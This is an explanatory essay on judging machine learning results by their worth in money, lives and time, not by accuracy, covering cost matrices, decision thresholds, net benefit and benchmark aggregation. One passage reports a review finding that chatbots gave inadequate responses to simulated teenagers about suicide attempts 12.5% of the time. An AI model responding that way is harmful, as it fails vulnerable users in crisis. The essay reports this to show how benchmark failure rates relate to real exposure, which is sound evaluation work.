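# Measuring what machine learning results are worth: money, lives and time beyond accuracy

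## What does an accuracy figure leave out?

In machine learning, programs work out rules from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. A spam filter learns from messages that people have marked as spam, and a diagnostic model learns from patients whose diagnosis doctors have confirmed. Researchers usually support a new learning method with a score, most often accuracy, which is the share of cases a model gets right. A typical paper reports a rise of one or two percentage points over the previous best.

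An accuracy figure measures how often a model's answers are correct, but it leaves out what those answers are worth to the patients, farmers or businesses whose problem the data came from. An impact measure is meant to capture that worth by counting what happens to people or organisations after someone uses the model, in units such as dollars saved, deaths averted or hours freed.

### How a benchmark produces a score

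Researchers split a collection of cases with known answers into a training set, which the model learns from, and a test set, which they use to score it. They score the model on cases it has not seen because it can do well on familiar ones simply by memorising them. A benchmark is a dataset that many research groups use in this way to rank their models against one another. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split the "one simple trick" on which the whole field depends.

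A long-serving mushroom benchmark in the University of California, Irvine (UCI) archive holds 8,124 records. Each record lists 22 features, such as odour and cap colour, and labels the mushroom edible or poisonous. The Wolfram Data Repository's version reserves 30% of the records, about 2,437, for testing. A model that labels 2,315 of those correctly has an accuracy of 95%.

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Mushroom* (1987) describes its records as "hypothetical samples" of 23 species from an Audubon Society field guide, and its poisonous class includes species whose edibility is unknown. So the 95% measures agreement with a cautious field guide. A forager would also want to know how many of the 122 errors were poisonous mushrooms that the model called edible. Accuracy counts these the same as edible mushrooms that the forager would throw away because the model called them poisonous.

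### Two kinds of error

Medical statisticians have a settled vocabulary for separating the two. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, work through a model named ADNEX, which estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant before a surgeon operates. The estimate helps surgeons choose between advanced and conservative surgery. The test data cover 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. Guidelines often recommend treating a woman as high risk if her estimated probability is 10% or more. That cut-off is the decision threshold, and it sorts the women into the four cells of a confusion matrix:

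| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags as high risk | 414 (true positives) | 164 (false positives) |
| Model does not flag | 20 (false negatives) | 296 (true negatives) |

Accuracy is 710 out of 894, or 79%. Sensitivity, the share of true cases that the model flags, is 414 out of 434, or 95%. Specificity, the share of non-cases that it does not flag, is 296 out of 460, or 64%. If the two error counts were swapped, so that the model missed 164 cancers and raised 20 false alarms, accuracy would still be 79%, but sensitivity would fall to 62%.

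The choice of threshold is a judgement about harm. Clinicians who choose 10% accept up to nine advanced operations on benign tumours for every one on a malignant tumour. Clinicians from different countries gave Van Calster and colleagues thresholds ranging from 5%, or up to 19 such operations for every cancer, to 40%, or up to three for every two cancers.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the base rate, how common the condition is among the cases the model sees. Among these women it was 49%. If a clinic used the model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, on 10,000 women of whom only 100 had cancer, it would flag about 95 of the 100, along with some 3,530 women who had no cancer. Fewer than 3% of its alarms would be right, and its accuracy would be about 65%. A useless model that called every tumour benign would score 99%. Benchmarks fix the base rate in advance, sometimes at a level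 with no obvious connection to the world. For example, according to OpenML (2014), a platform for sharing datasets, 48% of the records in the mushroom file are poisonous.

Another common score is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen true case a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. ADNEX has an AUC of 0.91, so if each woman who had cancer is paired with each woman who did not, the woman with cancer gets the higher score in about 91% of pairs. AUC depends only on this ranking. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, but following the model would then mean advising even women at extreme risk against advanced surgery.

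Root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, measures how far off predictions of quantities are. A bakery that misjudges demand by 1 loaf on Monday and 7 on Tuesday has an RMSE of 5, the same as a bakery that is off by 5 on both days. RMSE also doesn't distinguish overestimates from underestimates, so unsold bread and turned-away customers count the same.

Accuracy can fall even when a model's probabilities improve. Among these 894 women, 23% more had cancer than ADNEX's probabilities implied. Van Calster and colleagues corrected the probabilities with a simple statistical adjustment, which put more women above the 10% threshold but left their ranking, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. Sensitivity rose from 95.4% to 98.4% and specificity fell from 64.3% to 41.5%, or about 13 more cancers caught and 105 more women with benign tumours flagged. Accuracy fell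 from 79.4% to 69.1%.

But if finding one cancer justifies nine false alarms, 13 extra cancers justify up to 117 extra false alarms, so the corrected model is if anything slightly better. Net benefit, which subtracts false positives, weighted by their relative harm, from true positives, rose from 0.443 to 0.444. A researcher choosing by accuracy would have kept the version with the wrong probabilities because it scored ten points higher, although that advantage did not benefit patients. Van Calster and colleagues advise against using accuracy for models of this kind. It is reliable only at a threshold of 50%, where both kinds of error do equal harm, and doctors rarely need that threshold.

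### Wagstaff's complaint

In *Machine Learning that Matters* (2012), Kiri Wagstaff, a researcher at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, criticized the whole field for omissions like these. Wagstaff called accuracy and RMSE "abstract" metrics because they remove the details of the problem, usually so that researchers can compare numbers across domains. Wagstaff also objected that AUC averages over every possible threshold, including ones nobody would use, and gives false positives and false negatives equal weight.

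Van Calster and colleagues, writing twelve years later, reject the view that AUC is misleading, because it is meant to measure how well a model separates cases from non-cases, not to account for how much its errors matter. But they agree with its critics that no AUC value is high enough to show that a model is useful.

Wagstaff blamed researchers' incentives and divided a research programme into three stages. In the preparatory stage, researchers phrase a problem as a learning task, collect data and select features. In the middle stage, which Wagstaff labelled "the machine learning contribution", they choose or develop an algorithm, pick metrics and run experiments. In the last stage, they interpret the results, publicise them to the people who have the problem, and persuade those people to adopt the technique. Wagstaff argued that leading journals and conferences publish work from the middle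 stage and little else, so researchers don't have much reason to go further.

For evidence, Wagstaff surveyed 152 papers from the 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, leaving out cross-conference papers:

| Papers that | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| include experiments of some sort | 148 of 152 | 97% |
| use synthetic (computer-generated) data | 57 of 148 | 39% |
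| use UCI data | 55 of 148 | 37% |
| use only UCI or synthetic data | 34 of 148 | 23% |
| interpret results in the domain's terms | 1 of 148 | 1% |

(The paper prints the first share as 93%, which is an arithmetical slip.)

The last row is the most striking, since only one of the 148 papers explained what its results meant for the field the data came from. Reliance on UCI or synthetic data cannot be the whole explanation, because only 34 papers used nothing else and the other 114 used at least some data from elsewhere. Wagstaff offered two other explanations: machine learning researchers are seldom experts in the subject their data describe, and reviewers do not ask for this kind of interpretation. The count covers one conference in one year, and Wagstaff did not spell out what qualified as interpretation. It is also old, and a later section examines whether practice has changed.

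Besides the mushrooms, the archive's standard datasets included data on 150 iris flowers from a 1936 article by the statistician Ronald Fisher, which the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Iris* entry describes as "an exceedingly simple domain". Wagstaff wrote that a great many researchers had competed to classify the mushrooms and irises, with no visible effect on mycology or botany.

Carbonell (1992) had made this observation twenty years earlier in *Machine Learning: A Maturing Field*, his editorial as outgoing executive editor of the journal *Machine Learning*. He noted that researchers used the "standard Irvine data sets" to determine accuracy "without regard to performance on a larger external task". Wagstaff quoted this as an early sign of the trend. The remark is milder in context, where Carbonell was comparing branches of the field, some of which did measure how much a whole working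 system improved. He did care about the difference between a stored dataset and the world, however. In the same editorial, he proposed a challenge for a program to earn over a million dollars in a year with its investment strategy, and he ruled out tests on historical data.

A good argument for benchmarks is that they rank models reliably. *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) cites a 2019 experiment in which researchers recreated the test sets of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image-recognition benchmarks. The models' accuracy changed considerably on the new images, but their ranking stayed the same. Other researchers have since found cases where performance on the old and new test sets is unrelated, or where models that do better on one do worse on the other. A stable ranking may be enough for someone comparing algorithms, but a hospital deciding whether to buy a model also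 needs to know how accurate it will be on new data, and in the 2019 experiment the original accuracy figures did not carry over.

### Significant results and important ones

Authors often follow a score with a significance test, and Wagstaff complained that they use the test as a substitute for discussing whether the gain matters. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) gives the American Statistical Association's guidance on what such a test can show. Informally, a p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if a specified statistical model holds, such as one in which two classifiers are equally good. By convention, researchers call a result significant when the p-value is 0.05 or lower.

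The association's fifth principle is that a p-value does not measure the size of an effect or its importance. This is because a p-value also depends on sample size. If two classifiers have accuracies of 90.0% and 90.1%, each tested on its own sample of 10,000 cases, a standard test gives a p-value of about 0.8, which is not significant. With a million cases each, the same difference gives about 0.02 and can be reported as a significant improvement. A large improvement can also fail to reach significance in a small sample. If one classifier gets 45 of 50 cases right and another gets 48 of 50, the second has made 60% fewer errors, but the p-value is around 0.24.

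Statisticians can test whether a difference exceeds the smallest margin that would matter in practice, rather than whether it is zero. They call the range inside that margin the region of practical equivalence. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) treats two classifiers as practically equivalent if their average accuracy differs by less than one percentage point.

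This is better than testing against zero, but a fixed margin on accuracy has the same weakness as accuracy itself. If a new version of ADNEX missed 12 cancers instead of 20 and changed nothing else, missed cancers would fall by 40%, but accuracy would rise by only 0.9 points, so the two versions would count as equivalent under the one-point rule.

The margin therefore has to come from the domain. *Yield forecasting with machine learning and small data* (2021), a crop forecasting study, leaves users to set one that suits their metric and field. *The Quantification of Replicability* (2026) recommends reasoning like that behind medicine's minimal clinically important difference, roughly the smallest change that patients would notice as a benefit. Experimenters who test treatments also have to choose a margin, because a significant effect does not always lead to adoption, as *Sequential Test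 for Practical Significance* (2025) notes. Setting the margin is harder than doing the statistics, because it requires knowing how much harm a missed cancer or a lost tonne of grain does.

### What Wagstaff proposed

Wagstaff wanted researchers to measure the worth of their results directly wherever they could, in "dollars saved, lives preserved, time conserved, effort reduced" or improved quality of life, alongside the traditional scores. At a minimum, a paper could report what its gain in accuracy means for the original problem. Wagstaff expected measuring worth to also change earlier decisions, including which data researchers collect and what they train a model to optimise.

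Some domain experts would work with researchers to connect performance plots to the problem, and others would write short independent comments to accompany new methods. When choosing a problem, researchers would also consider how many people or species a solution would affect and what level of performance would improve on current practice. Six "Impact Challenges", such as saving $100 million through better decisions, were meant to give the field concrete goals.

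Wagstaff gave the example of a system by Warrick and colleagues (2010) that detects fetal hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen during labour. It could have caught half of the cases early enough for doctors to intervene, with a false positive rate of 7.5%. These figures are much more useful than an accuracy score because an obstetrician can judge from them whether the warnings are worth having. But they only measure detection. Wagstaff wrote that the system "literally saves babies", but the team was still working towards clinical trials, and nobody can know how many babies the warnings save until doctors act on them.

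Wagstaff anticipated the objection that researchers who develop general methods need a common measure across domains. Wagstaff replied that accuracy only appears to be one, since using it that way assumes that an x% improvement in one domain is equivalent to an x% improvement in another.

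## Why can equal percentage gains in two domains not be treated as equal?

Call this the equivalence assumption. Authors seldom write it down, but anyone who ranks methods by the points they add across several datasets relies on it. Wagstaff called it "usually unfounded", and the argument runs as follows:

1. Accuracy runs from 0% to 100% in every domain, whatever the cases are.
2. How much accuracy people need, and what they gain from more of it, differs between domains.
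3. Researchers who average accuracy over datasets, or who count two points on one dataset as equal to two points on another, ignore that difference.
4. Their comparison therefore cannot show how useful a method is, unless they also show that the gains are worth the same.

Wagstaff wrote that accuracy figures from different domains have "the same range, but not the same meaning". Botanists might be content with 80% accuracy in classifying irises, but someone about to eat a mushroom might want at least 99%. By contrast, Wagstaff argued, a method that raised a tyre business's profit by $10,000 a year and also spared patients 300 unnecessary operations a year would have shown that it was useful in very different domains, without any need to add dollars to operations.

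### What a percentage point is worth

Suppose one model sorts letters and another recommends biopsies. Each handles 100,000 cases a year and improves from 90% to 92% accuracy, so each makes 8,000 errors a year instead of 10,000. If a misrouted letter costs the post office $0.50, the first gain is worth $1,000 a year. If each error by the second model is an unnecessary biopsy costing $1,000, the second gain is worth $2 million a year, not counting the pain and worry it spares 2,000 people. The post office would have to sort 200 million letters a year for its two-point gain to be worth as much.

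When every error causes the same loss, the yearly value of a gain is the number of cases per year times the rise in accuracy times the loss per error. Accuracy figures leave out the number of cases and the loss per error.

The number of cases can differ between domains as widely as the cost. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a review of 210 benchmarks that test AI systems for harmful behaviour, gives an example. Claude 3 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 84.8% of those for sexual content. But in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, self-harm requests make up 0.05% of queries and sexual requests 5.93%. If both refusal rates rose by one percentage point, the model would refuse about 59 more sexual requests per 100,000 queries and, on average, half of one more self-harm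 request.

One harmful answer about self-harm may do more damage than 59 harmful answers about sex, so we cannot tell from the count alone which gain matters more. Yu and colleagues found that 166 of the 210 benchmarks relied mainly or only on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled reason for their levels.

The same failure rate can also create very different amounts of potential harm in two products. Yu and colleagues tested chatbots on simulated conversations with American teenagers about suicide attempts that led to injury. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol and Anthropic's claude-sonnet-5 each gave an inadequate response 12.5% of the time. But far more teenagers use ChatGPT, and the researchers estimated about 46,200 such interactions a month for OpenAI's model and 2,300 for Anthropic's. They estimated that the potential harm from OpenAI's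 model was roughly 14 times greater. These are rough estimates of exposure and don't count teenagers who came to harm, but they show why a one-point improvement would matter much more in OpenAI's product.

A two-point gain in accuracy can vary in value even on a single dataset, depending on which errors it removes. In the test of ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, two points of accuracy is 18 of the 894 women. A new version that caught 18 of the 20 missed cancers would raise accuracy from 79.4% to 81.4%, and so would one that removed 18 of the 164 false alarms. Surgeons who use the 10% threshold are treating one missed cancer as being as bad as nine false alarms, so for them the first version's gain is worth nine times as much as the second's.

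The starting level matters too:

| Change in accuracy | Points gained | Errors per 100,000 cases | Relative cut in errors | Average cases per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 52% | 2 | 50,000 to 48,000 | 4% | 2 to 2.1 |
| 90% to 92% | 2 | 10,000 to 8,000 | 20% | 10 to 12.5 |
| 98% to 99% | 1 | 2,000 to 1,000 | 50% | 50 to 100 |

Going from 98% to 99% accuracy is a gain of only one point, but it halves the errors. Whether to compare gains in points or relative cuts in errors depends on how the errors cause harm. The relative cut matters to someone who has to step in whenever a system fails, because the system now runs twice as long between failures. But for the post office, which loses $0.50 on every error, going from 90% to 92% prevents twice as many errors as going from 98% to 99% and is worth twice as much.

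The mix of tasks in a benchmark can also distort percentage gains. The forum post *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) describes the typical benchmark as a "grab-bag of tasks" with a scoring rule. If many of the tasks happen to be about equally difficult, a model that becomes slightly better at that level will gain many points at once. A ten-point gain early on may therefore reflect a different amount of progress from a ten-point gain later.

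Finally, a gain may be worth nothing until performance passes some threshold. Suppose one in five of the mushrooms a classifier calls edible is poisonous, and a forager picks ten of them. The chance that at least one is poisonous is 89%. With an improved classifier that is wrong one time in ten, the chance is still 65%. The forager would be foolish to trust either classifier, so the improvement from 80% to 90% is worth nothing to them. At one wrong call in a hundred, the risk is still about 10%, which suggests that Wagstaff's "99% (or higher)" should be a good deal higher than 99%. The risk falls to 1% only at around one wrong call in a thousand.

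Gains can also stop adding value once performance passes a threshold. Wagstaff compared this to a neighbour who runs two miles to fetch a doctor for a sick child and does not need to run at Olympic speed, so long as the doctor arrives in time. If 80% accuracy in classifying irises is enough for botanists, further gains are worth nothing to botany.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026), an essay on measuring AI progress, suggests that the same percentage gain may be worth different amounts in different domains. For an autopilot, perhaps only the last fractions of a percent matter, and anything less reliable is equally useless. For a system that attempts scientific breakthroughs, any success rate above zero might be transformative, and a higher rate would be a bonus.

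### What an average assumes

The simplest way to summarise a method's results on many datasets is to average them. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, looked at papers from five years of ICML that compared at least two classifiers. At most 10% of them reported an average over datasets in any year, and Demšar inferred that the community generally found such averages meaningless. Ranking systems by the arithmetic mean of their scores is now the prevailing approach, however, according to Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Arrow*.

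Whether an average is meaningful depends on the kind of scale behind the numbers. In the 1940s the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by which comparisons between their numbers are meaningful. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race. On an interval scale such as Celsius, equal steps represent equal differences, so going from 1° to 2° is the same increase as going from 2° to 3°. A ratio scale, such as length or temperature in kelvins, also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense.

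*Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) explains Stevens's argument that people should use only statistics whose conclusions stay the same after a switch between equally legitimate scales, such as inches and centimetres. Comparisons of averages stay the same between Celsius and Fahrenheit, because a city that is warmer on average in one is also warmer in the other. They can change on an ordinal scale, where any relabelling that keeps the order is legitimate, because some relabellings reverse which of two groups has the higher average.

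Accuracy is a ratio scale when it measures only the share of correct answers, since 20% is twice 10%. When it stands for something else, such as how useful a model is, Lewis argues that a higher score probably still means a better model, but the size of the gap no longer shows how much better. An average of accuracies can summarise usefulness only if a percentage point is worth the same anywhere on the scale and on every dataset. The starting level and thresholds undermine the first condition, and the example of letters and biopsies violates the second.

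Averaging accuracy across datasets also sets how much an error in one counts relative to an error in another, usually without anyone having chosen those weights. If a researcher scores a model on all 150 irises and all 8,124 mushrooms and weights both datasets equally, one misclassified iris lowers the average as much as about 54 misclassified mushrooms.

How much a percentage point is worth in each domain can decide which method is better. Suppose method A scores 92% on the letters and 90% on the biopsies, and method B scores 90% and 91.5%. A has the higher average, 91% against 90.75%. With 100,000 cases of each kind a year, a buyer who chose A over B would save $1,000 in misrouted letters but put 1,500 more people through an unnecessary biopsy.

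Averages also hide differences between models. The *BenchHub* project sorts benchmark questions by subject, skill and cultural context. Its paper *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) compared pairs of language models whose overall accuracies were within five points of each other and found that such models can have entirely different strengths and weaknesses.

Demšar allowed that averaging can make sense when the datasets pose related problems, such as records of the same disease from several hospitals. An error then does much the same harm wherever it happens, so the assumption that equal gains have equal worth is close to true.

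Not all statisticians accept Stevens's rules. Velleman and Wilkinson complain in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that people who apply the scale types have not dealt with the classical criticisms of them and ignore decades of developments in data analysis. But the case against averaging accuracy does not depend on Stevens. Averaging accuracy across the iris and mushroom datasets counts one iris as much as 54 mushrooms, and someone who rejects his whole typology still has to justify that weighting.

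### Asking only which method usually wins

Researchers who develop general methods can reasonably reply that they may not be trying to measure usefulness. Someone choosing a default method for future problems, with no idea how much harm its errors will do, wants to know which method tends to do better. Researchers can answer that question without assuming that a percentage point is worth the same in every domain.

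Geoffrey Webb, whom Demšar quotes, warned in 2000 that "it is debatable whether error rates in different domains are commensurable", meaning measurable in the same units. To avoid this problem, Demšar replaced the sizes of the differences with ranks. As an illustration, Demšar used 14 UCI datasets to compare the standard version of C4.5, a program that learns decision trees, with one that tunes how many examples each leaf must contain, and scored both by AUC.

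The simplest comparison is the sign test, which counts wins. The tuned version won on ten datasets, lost on two, including the irises, and tied on two, including the mushrooms, where both versions scored 1.000. Splitting the ties gives it 11 wins out of 14, just enough for significance at the 5% level. The test does not assume that scores are comparable across datasets, but one method must win almost every time for the difference to be significant.

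Demšar preferred the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test, which keeps a little more information. It ranks the 14 differences by size, ignoring direction, then adds up the ranks of the gains and the losses separately. The gains came to 93 and the losses to 12, and the smaller sum had to be 21 or less for significance. The largest gain, 0.063 on a lymphography dataset, has rank 14, and a gain of 0.005 on a sample of the "adult" dataset has rank 3.5. The first gain is about 13 times the second but counts only four times as much. Demšar wrote that the test assumes commensurability "only qualitatively", but it still treats 0.063 on one dataset as a bigger difference than 0.005 on another.

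For more than two methods, Demšar recommended the Friedman test, which ranks the methods on each dataset and compares their average ranks. Among four versions of C4.5, the standard version had an average rank of 3.14 and the best had 1.96, and the test rejected the hypothesis that all four were equally good.

Using ranks instead of raw scores solves several problems. A dataset with large numbers cannot dominate the comparison, one spectacular result cannot make up for many poor ones, and researchers can combine metrics that have different units. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026) uses ranks in its vision benchmark for these reasons, but acknowledges that they can lose nuance.

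Ranks don't reflect how much each win is worth. Suppose that methods A and B are compared at nine letter-sorting offices and one biopsy clinic, each with 100,000 cases a year. Method A wins by 0.1 percentage points at every office and loses by two points at the clinic. Nine wins out of ten is significant by the sign test. But A's wins prevent only 900 sorting errors a year, worth $450, while its loss leads to 2,000 extra unnecessary biopsies. In this case the average would have correctly favored B, because it takes some account of the size of each difference.

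Average ranks also depend on which other models are included. Gordienko and colleagues studied results from HELM, a project that scores language models on accuracy, speed and other measures. Its tests include MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. For one subject, world history, they ranked 15 models on accuracy, response time and answer length, then averaged the three ranks. Claude-3-Opus ranked above GPT-3.5. Then they added a sixteenth model, Llama-2, which was less accurate than all the others. It was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude-3-Opus's speed rank by one place but not GPT-3.5's. GPT-3.5 now ranked above Claude-3-Opus, although neither model's results had changed. They found reversals like this in 44 of the 57 subjects.

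Comparing models in pairs, with each metric as a vote, avoids that problem but can produce a circle. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on time and length. Gordienko and colleagues found such circles in 51 subjects. Their votes came from different metrics on one subject, but circles can arise in the same way when the votes come from different datasets.

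The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet a few reasonable conditions for every possible set of rankings. But pairwise voting does give a consistent order if the models can be lined up so that each metric's ranking peaks at one point and falls with distance from it in either direction. Gordienko and colleagues found that this condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they examined. Researchers can therefore sometimes say clearly which method usually wins, but they have to check that the rankings allow it.

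### Putting scores on a common scale

Many developers rescale results before averaging them, hoping to preserve the sizes of the gaps between scores. A common formula is (*s* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*), where *s* is the score, *f* is a lower reference score and *h* is an upper reference score. A score halfway between the references becomes 0.5 on every dataset, whether the original metric was accuracy or RMSE.

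When scores are rescaled between two reference scores, the choice of references determines how much a gain counts. *TML-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on data science competitions, gives the worst model in each competition a 0 and the best a 1. If the same method were applied to letter sorters that all score between 90.0% and 90.2%, and to biopsy models that score between 70% and 90%, a gain of 0.2 points on letters would count as much as a gain of 20 points on biopsies. With 100,000 cases each, 200 more correctly sorted letters would count as much as 20,000 more correctly classified biopsies.

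References also change. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developers replaced their upper reference with stronger models as work progressed, and they caution that aggregate scores are comparable only when the references are the same. Some metrics have no maximum. For these, *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the top of the scale at 1.25 times the best score so far, which gives the current best model 80 out of 100. At 1.5 times, the same model would get 67.

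Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, combines nine evaluations into one widely used index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a test of office work contributes 15% of the total. That test produces an Elo rating, a chess-style score based on head-to-head comparisons, and the firm subtracts 500 and divides by 2,000 to fit it into the index. An extra 100 Elo points therefore adds 0.75 points on the index's 100-point scale. A model can gain about the same amount by answering 75 more of the 1,000 questions in HLE-Diamond, an academic test, or by completing five more of the 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work at a computer's command line.

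Nobody has shown that these three gains are equally useful to anyone, and the weights used to compare them change. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave earlier versions of the academic and command-line tests weights of 12% and 16%. Both tests now have a weight of 10%. The firm warns that the index may not apply directly to every use.

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate a common scale from the data instead of choosing one. They assumed each model has a single capability, *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. The expected score is σ(*α*(*C* − *D*)), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. They fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The estimated capability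 was 1.60 for GPT-4 and 2.65 for GPT-5 at its high setting.

This approach accounts for the starting level. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, going from 90% to 92% takes 0.25 units of capability and going from 98% to 99% takes 0.70, so the one-point gain counts for nearly three times as much as the two-point gain. But that ratio depends on the curve, and Lewis points out that other curves can fit benchmark scores just as well and would space the models differently.

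Ho and colleagues acknowledged that it isn't clear what a capability of about 2.6 means. Epoch AI, the research organisation where several of them work, publishes a rescaled version of the index and calls a value on its own "an abstract number". It therefore converts each value back into the scores a model at that level would be expected to get on particular benchmarks.

Ho and colleagues also linked their capability scale to a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model can complete at a given success rate. Capability predicted the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85 (1 would be a perfect fit), and one extra unit of capability went with a time horizon about 40 times as long. This is easier to interpret than 2.6, but it still describes only the difficulty of test tasks, and an hour-long task may be worth a great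 deal or almost nothing.

A single capability score also doesn't show which tasks a model is good at. Claude models scored higher than the fitted curve predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and lower than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. A software company and a mapping company could therefore see the same two capability scores and be right to buy different models. To know how much it would gain from its choice, each company would also need to know how many cases it handles and what mistakes cost it.

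## How is a gain in accuracy converted into money or health?

The conversion starts with a cost matrix, a table that gives the cost of each kind of right and wrong decision. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) set out the standard theory of how to use one in machine learning. The costs in the matrix can be measured in money, wasted time or the severity of an illness.

### From costs to a decision threshold

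Suppose a clinic screens people for a disease. A missed case costs it $10,000 in later treatment, a false alarm costs $500 in follow-up tests and, for now, correct decisions cost nothing:

| | Person is ill | Person is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Model flags | $0 | $500 |
| Model does not flag | $10,000 | $0 |

If a model gives someone a 3% probability of being ill, not flagging them has an expected cost of 3% of $10,000, or $300. Flagging them has an expected cost of 97% of $500, or $485, so the clinic should not flag them. At a probability of 10%, the expected costs are $1,000 and $450, so the clinic should flag them.

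The two expected costs are equal when *p* × C_FN = (1 − *p*) × C_FP, where C_FN is the cost of a false negative (a miss) and C_FP the cost of a false positive. Solving for *p* gives the decision threshold that minimises cost, in the form that Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, give for cases where correct decisions cost nothing:

*p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

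Here the threshold is 500/10,500, or 4.8%. Anyone with a higher risk is worth flagging, even though someone at the threshold is 20 times more likely to be healthy than ill. If both errors cost the same, the threshold is 50%, which software often uses by default. *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, a documentation page for the machine learning library scikit-learn, calls this default "most likely not optimal for the task at hand".

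Correct decisions usually cost money too. If it costs $2,000 to treat a case that the model catches, catching it saves $8,000, not $10,000. Elkan's general formula uses the differences in cost between wrong and correct decisions, so the threshold rises to 500/8,500, or 5.9%.

Elkan warned that people often measure the entries of a cost matrix from different baselines. For example, a well-known dataset on German loan applicants comes with a matrix that assigns a cost of 5 to lending to someone who defaults, 1 to refusing someone who would have repaid, and 0 to the other two outcomes. But a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whether or not the applicant would have repaid, so both kinds of refusal must have the same cost. A consistent matrix would count every refusal as 0, a default as a loss of 5 and a repaid loan as a gain of 1.

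Under both versions, the bank should refuse anyone with more than a one-in-six chance of defaulting, so the mistake doesn't change its lending decisions, but it does distort totals. Elkan compared a bank that has one customer of each of the four kinds with a bank that lends to four people who all repay. The second bank ends up 8 units better off, but the published matrix gives a difference of 6. Reporting money saved therefore requires a correct baseline, even when the choice of threshold is unaffected.

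Costs can also differ from case to case. In another of Elkan's examples, a bank loses the full amount of a fraudulent card payment it approves and earns 2% of a legitimate one. Refusing a payment gains the bank $20 if it is fraudulent and loses $20 if it is legitimate. The bank should therefore refuse a $50 payment when the probability of fraud is above 23%, and a $5,000 payment when it is above 2.3%. A model that classifies more payments correctly than another can still lose more money if its errors are on larger payments.

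All these thresholds assume that the model's probabilities are right. ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, underestimates risk. When Van Calster and colleagues counted a missed cancer as nine times as bad as a false alarm, the formula gave a threshold of 10%, but a threshold of 6% gave the smallest weighted sum of errors on their data.

### A more accurate model that costs more

Suppose the clinic can choose between two models to screen 10,000 people, 500 of whom are ill. Model A has a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. Model B has 60% and 94%.

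| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 150 | 200 |
| False alarms | 950 | 570 |
| Accuracy | 89.0% | 92.3% |
| Cost of missed cases | $1,500,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Cost of false alarms | $475,000 | $285,000 |
| Total cost | $1,975,000 | $2,285,000 |
| Cost per person screened | $197.50 | $228.50 |

Model B is 3.3 points more accurate and costs the clinic $310,000 more. Flagging nobody would be even more accurate, at 95%, but would cost $5 million.

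Model A catches 50 more cases than Model B and raises 380 more false alarms. Model A is cheaper when a miss costs more than 7.6 times as much as a false alarm (380/50). If a false alarm costs $500, Model B is cheaper when a miss costs less than $3,800.

This break-even point depends on the base rate. If only 100 of the 10,000 people were ill, Model A would catch 10 more cases and raise 396 more false alarms, so a miss would have to cost at least 39.6 times as much as a false alarm to justify choosing it. At the clinic's prices, Model B would then cost $98,000 less. A saving calculated for one clinic may therefore be a loss at another, even if both models work just as well there.

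### Net benefit

Medical researchers usually do this calculation in a different unit. Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg (2016), in *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models*, compare it to working out a wine importer's profit. Someone who buys wine for €1 million and sells it for $1.5 million has to convert the euros into dollars before subtracting. Net benefit converts false positives into true positives in the same way:

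net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives, *n* is the number of people assessed and *p* is the decision threshold. The last term, *p*/(1 − *p*), is the weight of a false positive relative to a true positive. At the clinic's threshold of 500/10,500 it is 1/20, because a false alarm costs one twentieth as much as a miss.

Model A has a net benefit of 0.035 − 0.095/20, or 0.03025. Model B has 0.030 − 0.057/20, or 0.02715. The difference of 0.0031 is equivalent to finding 31 more ill people among the 10,000 without any extra false alarms. At $10,000 per ill person found, this is worth $310,000, the same as before. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) shows that, at any given threshold, the model with the higher net benefit always has the lower cost-based loss.

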